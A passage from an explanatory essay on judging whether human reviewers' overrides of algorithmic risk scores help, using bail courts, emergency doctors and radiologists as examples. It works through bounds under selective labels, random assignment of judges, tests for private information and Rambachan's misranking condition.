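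The assumption of equal agreement is doubtful here, though. Jail may change what people do afterwards, and the reviewer picked these defendants because of something their records didn't show. If agreement among the detained were only 75%, the range would be −80 to +520. Hospitals face a similar difficulty when they use an untested patient's later health to judge whether the patient had the condition.

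### Reference bounds from another design

Jin and colleagues also calibrated Λ using a job-training trial with 9,223 participants. Researchers randomly assigned eligibility for training, but about 23% of participants didn't comply with their assignment. Using random eligibility as an instrumental variable gives bounds on the effect of training without assuming any limit on what participants knew.

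They raised Λ until the marginal model's lower bound was no higher than the instrumental-variable bound for 80% of participants. This required a Λ of 2.5 for bounds on the effect of training, and 4.5 for bounds on earnings with and without it. The 80% threshold was also a choice, and Jin and colleagues describe how to select Λ as unresolved.

Matching bounds in this way shows how cautious a given Λ is, but does not measure private information. The instrumental-variable bounds may be wide because the instrument reveals little, and a large Λ would then reflect a weak instrument rather than well-informed participants. The method could still help a court that randomly assigns cases to reviewers in one building but not in another. The court could calibrate Λ in the first building and use it in the second, if reviewers in both have similar access to defendants.

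### Whom does a small Λ favour?

In most studies, assuming a small Λ makes the finding easier to believe. If mothers who smoke differ little from other mothers in unrecorded ways, smoking probably does lower birth weight. For overrides, a small Λ also limits how much good the reviewer can have done. At Λ = 1.5, for example, strict overrides lose at least 240 however well she chose.

A vendor who wants to abolish strict overrides could therefore present a small Λ as a modest assumption, and the calculation would show a net loss. The judges could fairly reply that the vendor had assumed their expertise adds little. A large Λ isn't neutral either, because moving from 1.5 to 3 raises the best possible total by 360 and lowers the worst by only 80. Whether this helps the judges depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the court will allow overrides only after evidence of a gain, a large Λ counts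 against the judges, since no overall gain is assured above 1.2.

The two sides might do better to set separate limits on how much safer and how much riskier the detained could be than released people with the same record. Rambachan and colleagues' method allows this, and when they analyzed the Australian loan data, they assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as funded ones. Suppose the judges and the vendor agree, before seeing the results, that the detained were at least as risky as released people with the same record and at most three times as risky. The overrides as a whole are then worth between +40 and +520, so both sides must accept that they helped. The strict overrides are worth between −360 and +120, so the two sides would still have to settle whether a reviewer could pick out people at least 2.5 times as likely to offend as others with the same record.

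## How much does random assignment of cases to reviewers narrow the bounds?

The judges and the vendor could settle much of their disagreement if another reviewer had released the kind of people this reviewer detained. That has probably happened in any court with several reviewers. Many courts assign cases by rota, so the choice of reviewer depends on when the police made the arrest and who was on duty. If a strict reviewer and a lenient one receive similar caseloads this way, the lenient one will release some people of the kind the strict one detains, and the log will record what those people did next.

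Suppose a lenient reviewer works alongside the original one in the example court, and the rota gives both the same mix of cases. Of the people whom the algorithm recommends releasing, the lenient reviewer releases 98% and the original reviewer releases 91.4%. Of all the people recommended for release in the lenient reviewer's caseload, 24% are released and then offend. Nobody knows whether the 2% he detains would have offended, so the share who would offend if everyone were released is between 24%, if none of the detained would, and 26%, if all of them would.

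The same range applies to the original reviewer's 7,000 cases because the caseloads are alike, so between 1,680 and 1,820 of those people would offend if released. The people she released committed 1,280 offences, so between 400 and 540 of the 600 she detained would have offended. Her strict overrides are therefore worth between +200 and +480. Using her log alone, the bounds were −600 and +600. Adding the gain of 400 from her lenient overrides gives a total between +600 and +880.

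The analyst can conclude that the reviewer chose well without assuming any limit on what the reviewer knew. In the marginal sensitivity model, an m of 400 or more requires a Λ of at least 3.3. An analyst who had set Λ to 1.9, assuming that private information mattered no more than having a job, would have ruled out every value of m that is still possible.

### Manski's instrumental-variable bounds

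The reviewer's identity serves here as an instrumental variable, meaning something that shifts the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Manski worked out the bounds that such a variable gives. Among cases with the same recorded facts, let p be the share who would offend if released. For reviewer j, let o_j be the share of cases in which j releases someone who then offends, and d_j the share whom j detains. The worst-case bounds from j's cases alone are

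o_j ≤ p ≤ o_j + d_j.

Random assignment adds the fact that p is the same for every reviewer, so it must satisfy all of their bounds at once:

max_j o_j ≤ p ≤ min_j (o_j + d_j).

The table adds a colleague who is strict but very good at spotting dangerous defendants.

| Reviewer | Share released | Share released who then offend, out of all cases | Possible values of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 18.3% | 18.3% to 26.9% |
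| Lenient | 98% | 24% | 24% to 26% |
| Strict and skilled | 88% | 13.5% | 13.5% to 25.5% |
| All three together | | | 24% to 25.5% |

The skilled colleague detains more people than anyone else but still narrows the range. In her caseload, 74.5% of people were released and committed no offence, so at most 25.5% of people can be would-be offenders. This lowers the maximum m from 540 to 505. In general, the reviewer whose cases reveal the most offenders sets the lower bound, and the reviewer whose cases reveal the most harmless people sets the upper bound.

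The range for p is at most as wide as the detention rate of the most lenient reviewer, because his own bounds are that wide and the other reviewers' bounds can only narrow them. In the example, each percentage point added to his detention rate allows up to 70 more values of m and widens the range for the value of the strict overrides by up to 140. That range is 280 at a detention rate of 2% and could be as wide as 700 at 5%. If he released everyone, m would have a single value. A court with fifty reviewers who all detain about a tenth of these defendants might therefore learn less than a court with two reviewers, one of whom detains almost nobody.

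We learn much less about the lenient reviewer from this method. He detained 140 of 7,000 people, and we can infer from his colleagues' cases only that at most 105 of those 140 would have offended if released, so his strict overrides could be worth anything from −140 to +70.

When the log contains many kinds of defendant, the analyst can calculate the bounds for each kind and then average them. This can narrow the bounds a lot, because the most lenient reviewer may differ from one kind to another. One might release nearly everyone charged with drug possession, and another nearly everyone charged with theft. Rambachan and colleagues use random assignment in this way to limit the gap between the offence rates of detained and released people with the same recorded facts. Without random assignment, a sensitivity analysis would have to assume those limits. With the original and lenient reviewers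 in the example, the gap is between 47 and 70 percentage points.

Random assignment can also show whether overrides help when both decisions have uncertain results. In the hospital example, 8,070 of the 10,000 patients had a good year: 80% of the 8,600 whose doctors followed the algorithm and 1,190 of the 1,400 whose doctors overrode it. Suppose another doctor receives similar patients and overrides the algorithm for only 2% of them, and that 78% of all her patients both receive the recommended treatment and have a good year. Following the algorithm every time would then give between 7,800 and 8,000 good years per 10,000 patients. The 1,400 overrides therefore gained between 70 and 270 good years, whereas bounds from the log alone always include zero.

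These ranges leave out sampling error. If the lenient reviewer also handled 7,000 cases, chance differences between the two caseloads would widen the range for m by about 100 at each end, enough to lower the minimum value of the strict overrides from +200 to about zero. With many reviewers, the range also tends to come out too narrow, because the formula uses the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound, and these tend to come from reviewers whose caseloads were unusual by chance.

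### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a related method called contraction, which tests whether an algorithm would do better than a strict reviewer who releases the same share of people. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues also used it in their bail study.

Suppose a lenient reviewer and a strict one each receive 1,000 similar cases. The lenient reviewer releases 900 people and the strict one releases 800, of whom 150 offend. The analyst ranks the lenient reviewer's 900 releases by the algorithm's risk score and treats the riskiest 100 as detained. The log shows how the remaining 800 behaved. If 120 of them offended, the algorithm appears to prevent 30 more offences than the strict reviewer while detaining the same number of people.

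Contraction's weakness is that it leaves out the 100 people the lenient reviewer chose to detain, some of whom the algorithm might have released if it worked alone. Suppose 40 of them are among the 800 people with the lowest scores. The algorithm would release those 40 along with the 760 lowest-scoring of the other 900. If 108 of the 760 offended, the algorithm's true total is between 108 and 148, depending on how many of the 40 would have offended. Contraction gives 120, which is correct only if the 40 would have offended as often as the 40 people who took their places in the calculation. Rambachan and colleagues point out that contraction returns one point from a range of possible values.

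The method therefore depends on reviewers having similar private information and using it about equally well. If the lenient reviewer is unusually perceptive, the people he detains are unusually dangerous, and the algorithm's results look better partly because of his judgement. The method can also compare policies only at release rates no higher than his.

Judges may not be alike enough for contraction, which allows them to differ in strictness but assumes that they otherwise notice the same things and respond in the same way. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) matched similar cases and found that the same judge reached similar outcomes 76% of the time, while different judges reached the same ruling only about 55% of the time, which is close to random guessing. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in strictness, but agreement this low makes the assumption hard to take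 for granted. Disagreement is useful for Manski's bounds, which depend on some judges releasing people whom others detain.

Both methods have trouble when reviewers agree too much. If every reviewer detains anyone who has threatened a victim, random assignment can't show what those defendants would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding information from consistent human decisions to the data when people believe the consistency comes from expertise. This may be sensible for training an algorithm, but it doesn't help an analyst test whether the reviewers have any expertise, because it assumes they do.

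### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

In the mid-Atlantic bail court that Angelova and colleagues studied, the choice of judge was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. The court operates day and night, seven days a week, and about 60 judges shared the work at any time. A core group covered the daytime shifts, while judges from nearby and senior judges covered nights, weekends and holidays. The sample included 27,503 defendants and 62 judges who each had at least 100 cases.

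In symbols, the study's comparison between judge j and the algorithm at the same release rate is

M_j − M_s(j),

where M_j is the misconduct rate among people judge j released and M_s(j) is the rate among everyone whose score is at or below the cutoff s(j), if all of them went free. A positive difference means that the judge did worse than the algorithm. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but prefers a different release rate scores zero.

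The court data give M_j directly, but M_s(j) includes people whom the judges detained. Because judges receive similar cases, this average risk is the same for all of them, just as p is in Manski's bounds. We could estimate it almost exactly from the cases of a judge who released nearly everybody below the cutoff. Such a judge could be lenient in general, or follow the algorithm below the cutoff and be strict above it.

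When no judge releases everyone, Angelova and colleagues extrapolate. They plot each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, fit a straight line and extend it to a release rate of 100%. In the example court, the offence rate among released people is 20% for the original reviewer and 24.5% for the lenient one. A line through these two points reaches 25.9% when everyone is released. This puts m at 530 and the value of the strict overrides at +460, a single number inside the range from +200 to +480. The analyst must assume that the trend continues beyond the most lenient reviewer.

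In the real court, the line gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% (standard error 1.0 percentage points) if judges had released everybody, and 13.8% (standard error 0.8 points) if they had released everyone the algorithm recommended releasing. The researchers repeated this at a series of score cutoffs, covering release rates from just under 70% to 100%, and joined the results to trace the algorithm's performance at every judge's release rate.

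At the judges' existing release rates, misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than under the algorithm, according to the 2023 working paper. In the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, Angelova and colleagues report that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and 10% did better. The standard error of the 90% figure is 6.1 points in the working paper. There, an estimated 69% of judges also did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random, although that figure is much less certain. Following the algorithm at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 offences a year.

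On these estimates, the judges did worse than chance because the people they released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have offended if released, though sampling error alone could raise this to about 20%. On average, the judges were more like the reviewer who detained people for looking nervous than the one who detained 600 people for good reasons. Releasing everyone would still increase offences from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would be free, even though the misconduct rate among released people would fall.

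The exceptional 10% of judges matter for policy because their advantage appears to come from private information, which a ban on overrides would waste. These judges are hard to identify because the estimates for individual judges are generally too noisy to rank them reliably. Override frequency, experience and political affiliation did not predict performance, though former police officers were less likely to be in the skilled group. Performance did persist over time. After allowing for noise, judges' results in the first and second halves of their cases had a correlation of 0.64. A court with long records could therefore learn something about its judges, but taking discretion away from an individual judge on the basis of a few hundred cases would be risky.

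### Replacing part of the extrapolation with bounds

Most of the narrowing in these results comes from random assignment. When Angelova and colleagues ignored it and used only worst-case bounds, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

They also tried a compromise between bounds and extrapolation. For each score cutoff, they found the most lenient judge's release rate and used the fitted line to estimate the misconduct rate at that point. They didn't extrapolate further, and instead assumed that anywhere from none to all of the remaining defendants would commit misconduct. For example, if the most lenient judge released 97% of a group and the estimated misconduct rate among those released was 14%, the rate for the whole group would be between 13.6% and 16.6%.

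Even on the assumptions most favourable to the judges, at least 87% of them did worse than the algorithm. The result hardly changed because at least one judge generally released every defendant in the groups with lower risk scores, which left little to bound. This is strong evidence that the finding doesn't come from extending the line too far. The variant still uses the line to estimate misconduct at the most lenient judge's release rate, instead of using that judge's cases alone. Pooling the judges' cases reduces noise but requires more assumptions than Manski's bounds do.

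Other choices also made little difference. Fitting the line with more weight on judges with high release rates lowered the estimated risk for all defendants from 14.7% to 13.5%, which makes the algorithm look slightly better. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95% when they were compared with a more sophisticated machine-learning algorithm.

### Are the caseloads really alike?

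Differences between caseloads that are too small for staff to notice can overturn a conclusion. Suppose the lenient reviewer in the example works on nights when the police bring in riskier people, and his defendants are 2 percentage points more likely to offend than the original reviewer's. The risk in her caseload is then between 22% and 24%, m is between 260 and 400, and her strict overrides are worth between −80 and +200. This range includes zero, so we can no longer conclude that her strict overrides helped.

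In the mid-Atlantic court, different judges cover different shifts, so Angelova and colleagues compare judges only after adjusting for shift and time period. After this adjustment, they found that all recorded characteristics were balanced across judges. Unrecorded characteristics could still differ, but there is no obvious reason why the rota would cause this. The adjustment also assumes that shifts affect all judges similarly, so that a judge who is lenient by day is also lenient at night. The results were similar without the adjustment.

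The bounds provide another check on the assumptions. Suppose a new reviewer releases 95% of the people whom the algorithm recommends releasing, and those who go on to offend make up 18% of the caseload. The risk is then at most 23%, but the lenient reviewer's cases imply that it is at least 24%. If the gap is too large to be chance, either the caseloads differ or the reviewers affect who offends. Overlapping bounds don't prove that the assumptions hold, however, and wide bounds will overlap even when the caseloads are quite different.

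### Does the reviewer affect the outcome?

The method also requires that the reviewer affect the outcome only by releasing or detaining the person. But judges can also require treatment for drug use, order supervision or set money bail, and any of these might change what a defendant does after release.

Suppose the lenient reviewer orders supervision that prevents some offences. Then more than 24% of his caseload would have offended under ordinary release, so the lower bound remains valid, but the upper bound of 26% may be too low. If his decisions instead made people more likely to offend, the lower bound and the estimated value of his colleague's overrides could both be too high.

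This could matter in the mid-Atlantic court. Among defendants with the same risk scores, the skilled judges were 12.8 percentage points more likely than the others to impose pretrial supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. The less skilled judges set money bail more often. Angelova and colleagues cite research that found no effect of money bail on misconduct after release, which eases the concern about bail but not about the other conditions. Some judges may have lower misconduct rates partly because they choose better conditions, rather than because they choose better whom to release. That would still be a benefit of human discretion, but not evidence that these judges predict risk well.

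### What happens when reviewers differ in skill?

Economists who use judges as an instrumental variable often assume monotonicity, which means that a lenient judge releases everyone a stricter judge would release, plus some others. Judges then differ only in how strict they are, and the people whom one judge would release and a stricter one would not can be studied as a group. In the example, the lenient reviewer releases 460 more people from 7,000 cases than his colleague would, and sees 400 more offences. Under monotonicity, 87% of those 460 people would have offended.

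Without monotonicity, the 87% doesn't describe any actual group. The lenient reviewer may detain some people whom his colleague would release, because he misses the threat that worried her and reacts to something else. Two reviewers with different skills will usually each detain some people the other would release. Even if a skilled reviewer and one who follows misleading cues detain equally many people from identical caseloads, they will detain different people, which monotonicity rules out.

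The court data contradict monotonicity too. Angelova and colleagues found that, at the same release rate, misconduct differed by 6.6 percentage points between judges at the 90th and 10th percentiles. Misconduct also did not rise with the release rate, although it should if every judge released the safest people first. Rambachan and colleagues also consider the assumption particularly unlikely to hold when the instrument is random assignment of decision-makers.

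Manski's bounds don't need monotonicity, and assuming it would not narrow the range for m in the example. Under monotonicity, the original reviewer would have detained all 140 people the lenient reviewer detains, but nobody would know how many of them would have offended if released, so m could still be anything from 400 to 540.

Extrapolation doesn't need monotonicity either, but it can go wrong if skill and leniency are related. Suppose 25% of all defendants would offend if released. Strict judges release 80% of defendants at random, so 25% of the people they release offend. Lenient judges release 95% and detain only people who would offend, so 21.1% of the people they release offend. A line through these points falls to 19.7% at a release rate of 100%, but the true rate is 25%. Manski's bounds would rule out this estimate, because the lenient judges' released offenders already make up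 20% of their caseload.

Angelova and colleagues found skilled judges spread evenly across the range of release rates, which makes this kind of error less likely in the court they studied. This evidence is partly circular, because they measured skill against the algorithm's extrapolated misconduct rates. The many judges with high release rates support the line better, because they leave only a short distance to extrapolate.

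## Can data show that reviewers know something the log does not?

A reviewer can beat an algorithm without having private information, so her results alone don't prove that she has any. A more direct test is to compare cases with identical records. If she decides them differently and is right more often than chance would allow, she must be using something outside the record. Alur and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test and tried it on emergency-room doctors.

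### Swapping predictions between matched cases

The null hypothesis is that the expert's prediction Ŷ is unrelated to the outcome Y among cases with the same recorded facts X:

Y ⟂ Ŷ | X.

The test has four steps:

1. Find L pairs of cases whose recorded facts are the same, or as close as possible, using each case at most once.
2. Toss a fair coin for each pair. On heads, exchange the two predictions and leave the outcomes where they are.
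3. Count the prediction errors in the resulting data set, and repeat the whole procedure K times.
4. Calculate τ, the share of swapped data sets with fewer errors than the real one, breaking ties at random.

If the expert has no private information, the swapped predictions are as plausible as the real ones, and τ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A very small τ is evidence against the null hypothesis, because it means the real predictions fit the outcomes better than nearly all the swapped ones.

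When predictions and outcomes are both yes or no, a swap matters only if the two cases differ in both prediction and outcome. The swap then creates two errors if the expert was right about both cases and removes two if she was wrong about both. The two errors are always one false alarm and one missed case, so the result doesn't depend on which kind of error is worse.

Alur and colleagues prove a limit on how often the test wrongly detects expertise:

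P(τ ≤ α) ≤ α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1).

Here α is the analyst's chosen false-alarm rate, such as 5%, and the last term is tiny if K is large. The middle term allows for imperfect matches, where the real arrangement of the predictions may be more likely than the swapped one even under the null hypothesis. ε is the largest departure from 50–50. With 100 pairs, an ε of 0.001 adds almost 10 percentage points to the limit, so the guarantee is strong only when the pairs match exactly or very nearly.

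### Doctors and bleeding patients

The study covered 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors decided whom to hospitalise. A standard risk measure, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, combines nine facts such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and liver disease. The researchers treated each decision to hospitalise as a prediction that the patient would have a bad outcome, meaning urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home.

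| Pairs of patients | Pairs that don't match exactly | Doctors right about both | Doctors wrong about both | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 265 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

We can check the first row by hand. Only six pairs matter, so guessing would make 64 patterns equally likely. One pattern has all six right, and six have five right. Counting half of the ties gives (1 + 3)/64, or 6.3%. This is not quite significant at the usual 5% level, although the longer rows leave little doubt that the doctors knew something. A court that ran the test on a short log and found no significant result would therefore have only weak evidence that its reviewers lacked private information.

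The doctors were right about 55% of patients, while a rule of hospitalising everyone with a score above 7 would have been right about 79%. Much of the difference came from caution, since the doctors hospitalised 99% of the patients who had a bad outcome and the rule would have hospitalised only 73%. The doctors could still have had useful information that the score ignores, such as whether a patient took blood thinners.

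The test detects information missing from X, but X may omit some of what the log contains. The score reduces blood pressure to a three-point scale, so a doctor who read the actual number had information that the score omits. When Alur and colleagues matched patients on the original measurements, they found no identical pairs, but among the closest 1,000 pairs the doctors were still right in 36 and wrong in 6. An analyst looking for information missing from the whole log must match on everything in it, which makes exact matches scarce.

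### What missing outcomes do to the test

The test assumes that the analyst sees every outcome and that the prediction doesn't affect the outcome. The hospitals came fairly close to meeting these assumptions, because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, decided who needed urgent treatment, and readmissions revealed some mistaken discharges. But the data covered readmissions only within the same hospital system, so a patient who went elsewhere counted as correctly discharged. Being in hospital may also make urgent treatment more likely. Either problem could make the doctors look better informed than they were.

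The problem is much worse in a bail log, because a useful pair needs one released person and one detained person, and the detained person's outcome is always missing. Suppose an analyst matches each of the 600 strict overrides in the example with a released person. If 420 of the detained would have offended and the analyst could see this, we would expect the reviewer to be right about both people in 336 pairs and wrong about both in 36. If the analyst instead took the log's zeros for the detained as good behaviour, the expected counts would be 0 and 120, so every informative pair would count against the reviewer, whatever she knew. Dropping the detained doesn't help either, because everyone left was released and there are no differing decisions to swap.

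A court could partly avoid this by having reviewers write down a risk rating before each decision. An analyst could then swap ratings between released people who have the same record. If neither the ratings nor the decisions contained private information about risk, the ratings would be unrelated to offending among these people, so a small τ would be evidence of private information. The test would not show how many of the detained would have offended if released.

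Random assignment provides another test. If no reviewer had information about risk beyond the recorded facts, the people each one released would offend at about the same rate. In the example court the rates are 20% for the original reviewer and 24.5% for her lenient colleague, a gap of about six standard errors. At least one of them must be responding to something related to risk but missing from the log. The gap alone doesn't show that either reviewer interprets that information correctly, since a reviewer who misreads nervousness would also produce a gap.

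### Cases that look alike to an algorithm

Exact matches are scarce even when the log records only a few inputs. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) grouped 2,893 of the bleeding patients by the score's nine inputs and got 669 groups, most with only a few people.

A less demanding approach is to group cases that a chosen class of algorithms can't usefully tell apart. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, call a group S indistinguishable if every algorithm f in the class satisfies

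|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where α is now a small tolerance. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together, so within the group the algorithms' predictions have almost no relation to the outcome. If the expert's predictions do have one, she is adding something. For algorithms that give yes-or-no answers, the paper proves that if one of them could account for everything her predictions reveal, the covariance between her predictions and the outcomes would be at most √(α/2). With α at 0.005 the limit is 0.05, and a larger covariance means that no algorithm in the class can replace her.

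They applied this to 500 chest X-rays, three radiologists and eight algorithms that looked for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were no more accurate than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms diagnosed the condition in the same 148 patients (29.6% of the total), and the radiologists could still tell some of these patients apart. Among these 148, one radiologist correctly cleared 43% of those without the condition while recognising 84% of those with it.

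The radiologists saw only the images that the algorithms saw, so they had no private information. They learned more from those images than the eight algorithms did, and a better algorithm might match them. The result supports keeping a radiologist alongside those eight algorithms, but it is not evidence that the data are missing information.

Alur and colleagues sorted the bleeding patients into seven groups that no small decision tree could usefully divide further. The doctors' decisions still helped predict outcomes within these groups, but adding them to the predictions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a significant improvement.

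The doctors' knowledge was more useful when applied selectively. One policy used the doctors' decisions for a single group of patients and automated the other 86% of decisions. It hospitalised 54% of the patients who had no bad outcome, compared with 77% under the doctors alone. However, it caught only 97.4% of bad outcomes, below the 99% minimum in clinical guidelines.

### What do skilled judges know?

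Angelova and colleagues looked for private information indirectly. They trained a machine-learning model to predict judges' release decisions from the facts the algorithm uses, with separate versions for more and less skilled judges. They then estimated what the misconduct rate would be if each judge kept her usual release rate but released the people with the highest predicted chance of release. This approximates how each judge would decide if she followed her usual patterns but used only the information available to the algorithm.

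The two versions performed almost identically, so the two groups of judges seem to use the recorded facts in much the same way. But the skilled judges did better than their model, and the less skilled judges did worse than theirs. The misconduct rate in the less skilled judges' cases was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's, and their use of the recorded facts explained only 0.7 points of that gap. The rate in the skilled judges' cases was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the same factor explained about 0.2 points. Adding facts coded from the risk reports, such as homelessness, explained no more of the skilled judges' advantage. Most of it must have come from something else they noticed, or from combinations of facts that the model missed.

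This is partly circular because the researchers sorted the judges by performance. A judge who was just lucky would be more likely both to land in the skilled group and to beat the model. But judges' results persisted over time, which suggests that luck is not the whole explanation.

The risk reports also contain clues about how private information can mislead. Less skilled judges were more likely to detain people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, although that charge predicted misconduct.

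Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges to rank the factors they consider when setting money bail. Skilled and less skilled judges gave similar answers about the facts the algorithm uses. Among the other factors, the skilled judges put far more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the less skilled judges on demographic factors such as race. The survey is more useful for suggesting what courts might start recording than for proving what makes a judge skilled, because people don't always know why they decide as they do and the question was about money bail.

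### Knowledge that changes no decision

Suppose 24% of 7,000 people with the same recorded facts would offend if released. The reviewer notices a cue in 700 of them, of whom 42% would offend, compared with 22% of the other 6,300. People with the cue are nearly twice as likely to offend, so the cue carries information that the log lacks. Its value depends on how bad an offence is compared with a needless detention.

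| An offence is | Detain if the risk is above | Best decision without the cue | Best decision with the cue | Value of the cue, in needless detentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as bad | 50% | release everyone | release everyone | 0 |
| twice as bad | 33.3% | release everyone | detain the 700 | 182 |
| five times as bad | 16.7% | detain everyone | detain everyone | 0 |

In the middle row, detaining the 700 prevents 294 offences, which count as much as 588 needless detentions, and causes 406 needless detentions. In the other two rows, the best decision is the same with or without the cue, so the cue has no value.

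Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, express this as an identity. Let b be the estimated risk from the recorded facts and b_h the estimate after learning the reviewer's information h. V is the expected value of the best decision at a given risk, and r_a is the expected value of a, the decision that was best at b. Then

E[V(b_h)] − V(b) = E[V(b_h) − r_a(b_h)].

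The left side is the value of the information. The right side is the average loss from keeping the original decision after learning h, which the paper calls boundary regret. The proof needs only the fact that the revised risks average out to the original risk, as 42% and 22% average out to 24% in the example. The expected value of keeping a is therefore V(b), and substituting that expected value for V(b) on the left gives the right side. Boundary regret is zero unless some possible h makes another decision better than a.

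The identity is a version of a result long known in decision theory. It gives the most that the information could be worth, but an actual reviewer can do worse. If the two errors are equally bad and she detains all 700 people anyway, she prevents 294 offences and causes 406 needless detentions, a net loss of 112. If every outcome were visible, matching the 700 with people who lack the cue would produce about 229 pairs in her favour and 89 against. The swapping test would therefore give overwhelming evidence that she has private information, even though her overrides did more harm than good.

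Shah and colleagues studied how often knowledge and value diverge in practice, using 500 chest X-rays, an image-reading model and five radiologists. Each radiologist checked for five conditions, giving 25 reader–task pairs. For each image, they measured how much the radiologist's opinion improved the model's prediction and its boundary regret. They then calculated the correlation between the two measures under three reward schemes, and repeated the analysis with more models and readers.

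| Reward scheme | Treat as diseased above | Average correlation | Pairs with any decision value | Correlation across 240 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally bad | 1/2 | +0.48 | 25 of 25 | +0.47 |
| Missed disease five times as bad | 1/6 | −0.05 | 25 of 25 | +0.20 |
| False alarm five times as bad | 5/6 | −0.11 | 7 of 25 | −0.06 |

The negative correlation in the last row is small and comes from only seven pairs, so it does not show that knowledgeable readers are less useful. The other 18 pairs provide better evidence, since in those the radiologist's opinion had no estimated decision value for any image. The model rarely put the risk near 5/6, and one more opinion was seldom enough to move it past that threshold.

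The difference affects which images a hospital should have its radiologists review. When false alarms and misses were equally bad and there was time to review 10% of the images, choosing them by expected boundary regret gained 0.088 per image across the whole set. Choosing them by how much the radiologist was likely to improve the prediction gained 0.046. When false alarms were five times as bad as misses, neither method gained more than 0.003.

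These results depend on estimates of how each opinion changes the risk. The study also used the majority vote of the other radiologists as the correct diagnosis, so a reader who shared her colleagues' mistakes would still count as right. It had a diagnosis for every image, whatever the reader decided, but an override log doesn't have an outcome for every case. For the strict overrides in the bail example, the revised risk averages m/600, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100% based on the log alone.

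In the bail example, the lenient colleague's cases imply that at least 67% of the 600 would have offended. Detaining them was therefore better than releasing them if a needless detention is less than twice as bad as an offence.

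## Can data reveal mistakes that no private information would excuse?

A reviewer whose overrides look bad has two defences that are hard to refute from a log. She can say that she knew something nobody recorded, or that she weighs offences against needless detentions differently from the algorithm's designers. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) worked out when data can rule out both defences at once. An earlier version with the same title, Rambachan (2022), gives the proofs and detailed results for judges in New York City.

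Rambachan asks whether any preferences in a stated class, combined with any private information, would make the reviewer's decisions optimal for someone with accurate beliefs about risk. If none would, Rambachan concludes that the reviewer makes systematic prediction mistakes.

### What counts as an excuse

The analyst first splits the recorded facts X into two parts. X₀ contains facts that may affect how much the reviewer minds each kind of error, and X₁ contains those she uses only to predict risk. For example, if she is more reluctant to jail young people, age belongs in X₀. A history of missed court dates belongs in X₁ if it matters to her only because it predicts that the defendant will miss more.

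The class of preferences is broad, since the weight given to each kind of error can differ for every value of X₀. As before, someone who thinks an offence is c times as bad as a needless detention should detain anyone whose risk is above t = 1/(1 + c). The threshold t can therefore vary with X₀, but it must be the same for everyone with the same X₀.

An excuse consists of a threshold for each value of X₀ and a description of the private information U. Together they must meet three conditions:

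1. Given X and U, the reviewer always makes the decision with the lower expected cost.
2. Among people with the same X and U, her decisions are unrelated to who would offend, since she can't respond to facts she doesn't have.
3. The decisions and outcomes match the log, and the missing outcomes stay within whatever bounds the analyst has for them.

Her beliefs are accurate if they are right on average for each kind of record, as the model assumes. She can still assign different risks to people with the same record, as with the cue in the earlier example, provided the differences are real. The model doesn't limit how much she might know, so it treats her decisions as mistakes only if no private information could justify them.

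### When every decision has an excuse

In the example log, 25% of the 800 people released by lenient overrides offended. An analyst who knows nothing about the missing outcomes cannot rule out that all 600 people detained by strict overrides, and all 2,200 people in agreed detentions, would have offended if released. Any threshold from 25% to 100% would then excuse every decision the reviewer made. Rambachan proves that the decisions in any log can be excused this way, because the analyst can always suppose that everyone in jail would have offended and that the reviewer knew it.

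Learning more about the missing outcomes may not reveal a mistake. Suppose the court discovered that 132 of the 600 people the reviewer detained, or 22%, would have offended. She released others whose risk was 25%. But the two groups have different recorded facts, and if all of those facts may affect her preferences, she could have a threshold of 21% for the group she detained and 26% for the group she released. These preferences would be odd, but the data couldn't rule them out.

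The one exception is the reviewer who detained people for looking nervous, jailing a group with a 5% risk and releasing people with the same record whose risk was 20%. No preferences based on recorded facts can excuse that, though the analyst would need good bounds on the missing outcomes to discover it.

### The misranking condition

A more useful test needs both some recorded facts that affect only predicted risk and informative bounds on the missing outcomes. Among people with recorded facts x₀ and x₁, let μ₁(x₀, x₁) be the offence rate of those the reviewer released, and let μ̄₀(x₀, x₁) be the highest possible rate of those she detained.

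If her decisions have an excuse, everyone she released had a risk no higher than t, given what she knew. The average for any group of released people is then also no higher than t. In the same way, the average risk in any group she detained is at least t, so the highest possible average must be at least t too. For people who share the same x₀, this means that

μ₁(x₀, x₁) ≤ t(x₀) ≤ μ̄₀(x₀, x₁′)

for every pair of records x₁ and x₁′. A suitable threshold exists only if

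max μ₁(x₀, x₁) ≤ min μ̄₀(x₀, x₁′),

where the maximum and minimum are over all the records in X₁. If the inequality fails, the reviewer has misranked people: she released some who were riskier, on average, than others she detained could possibly have been.

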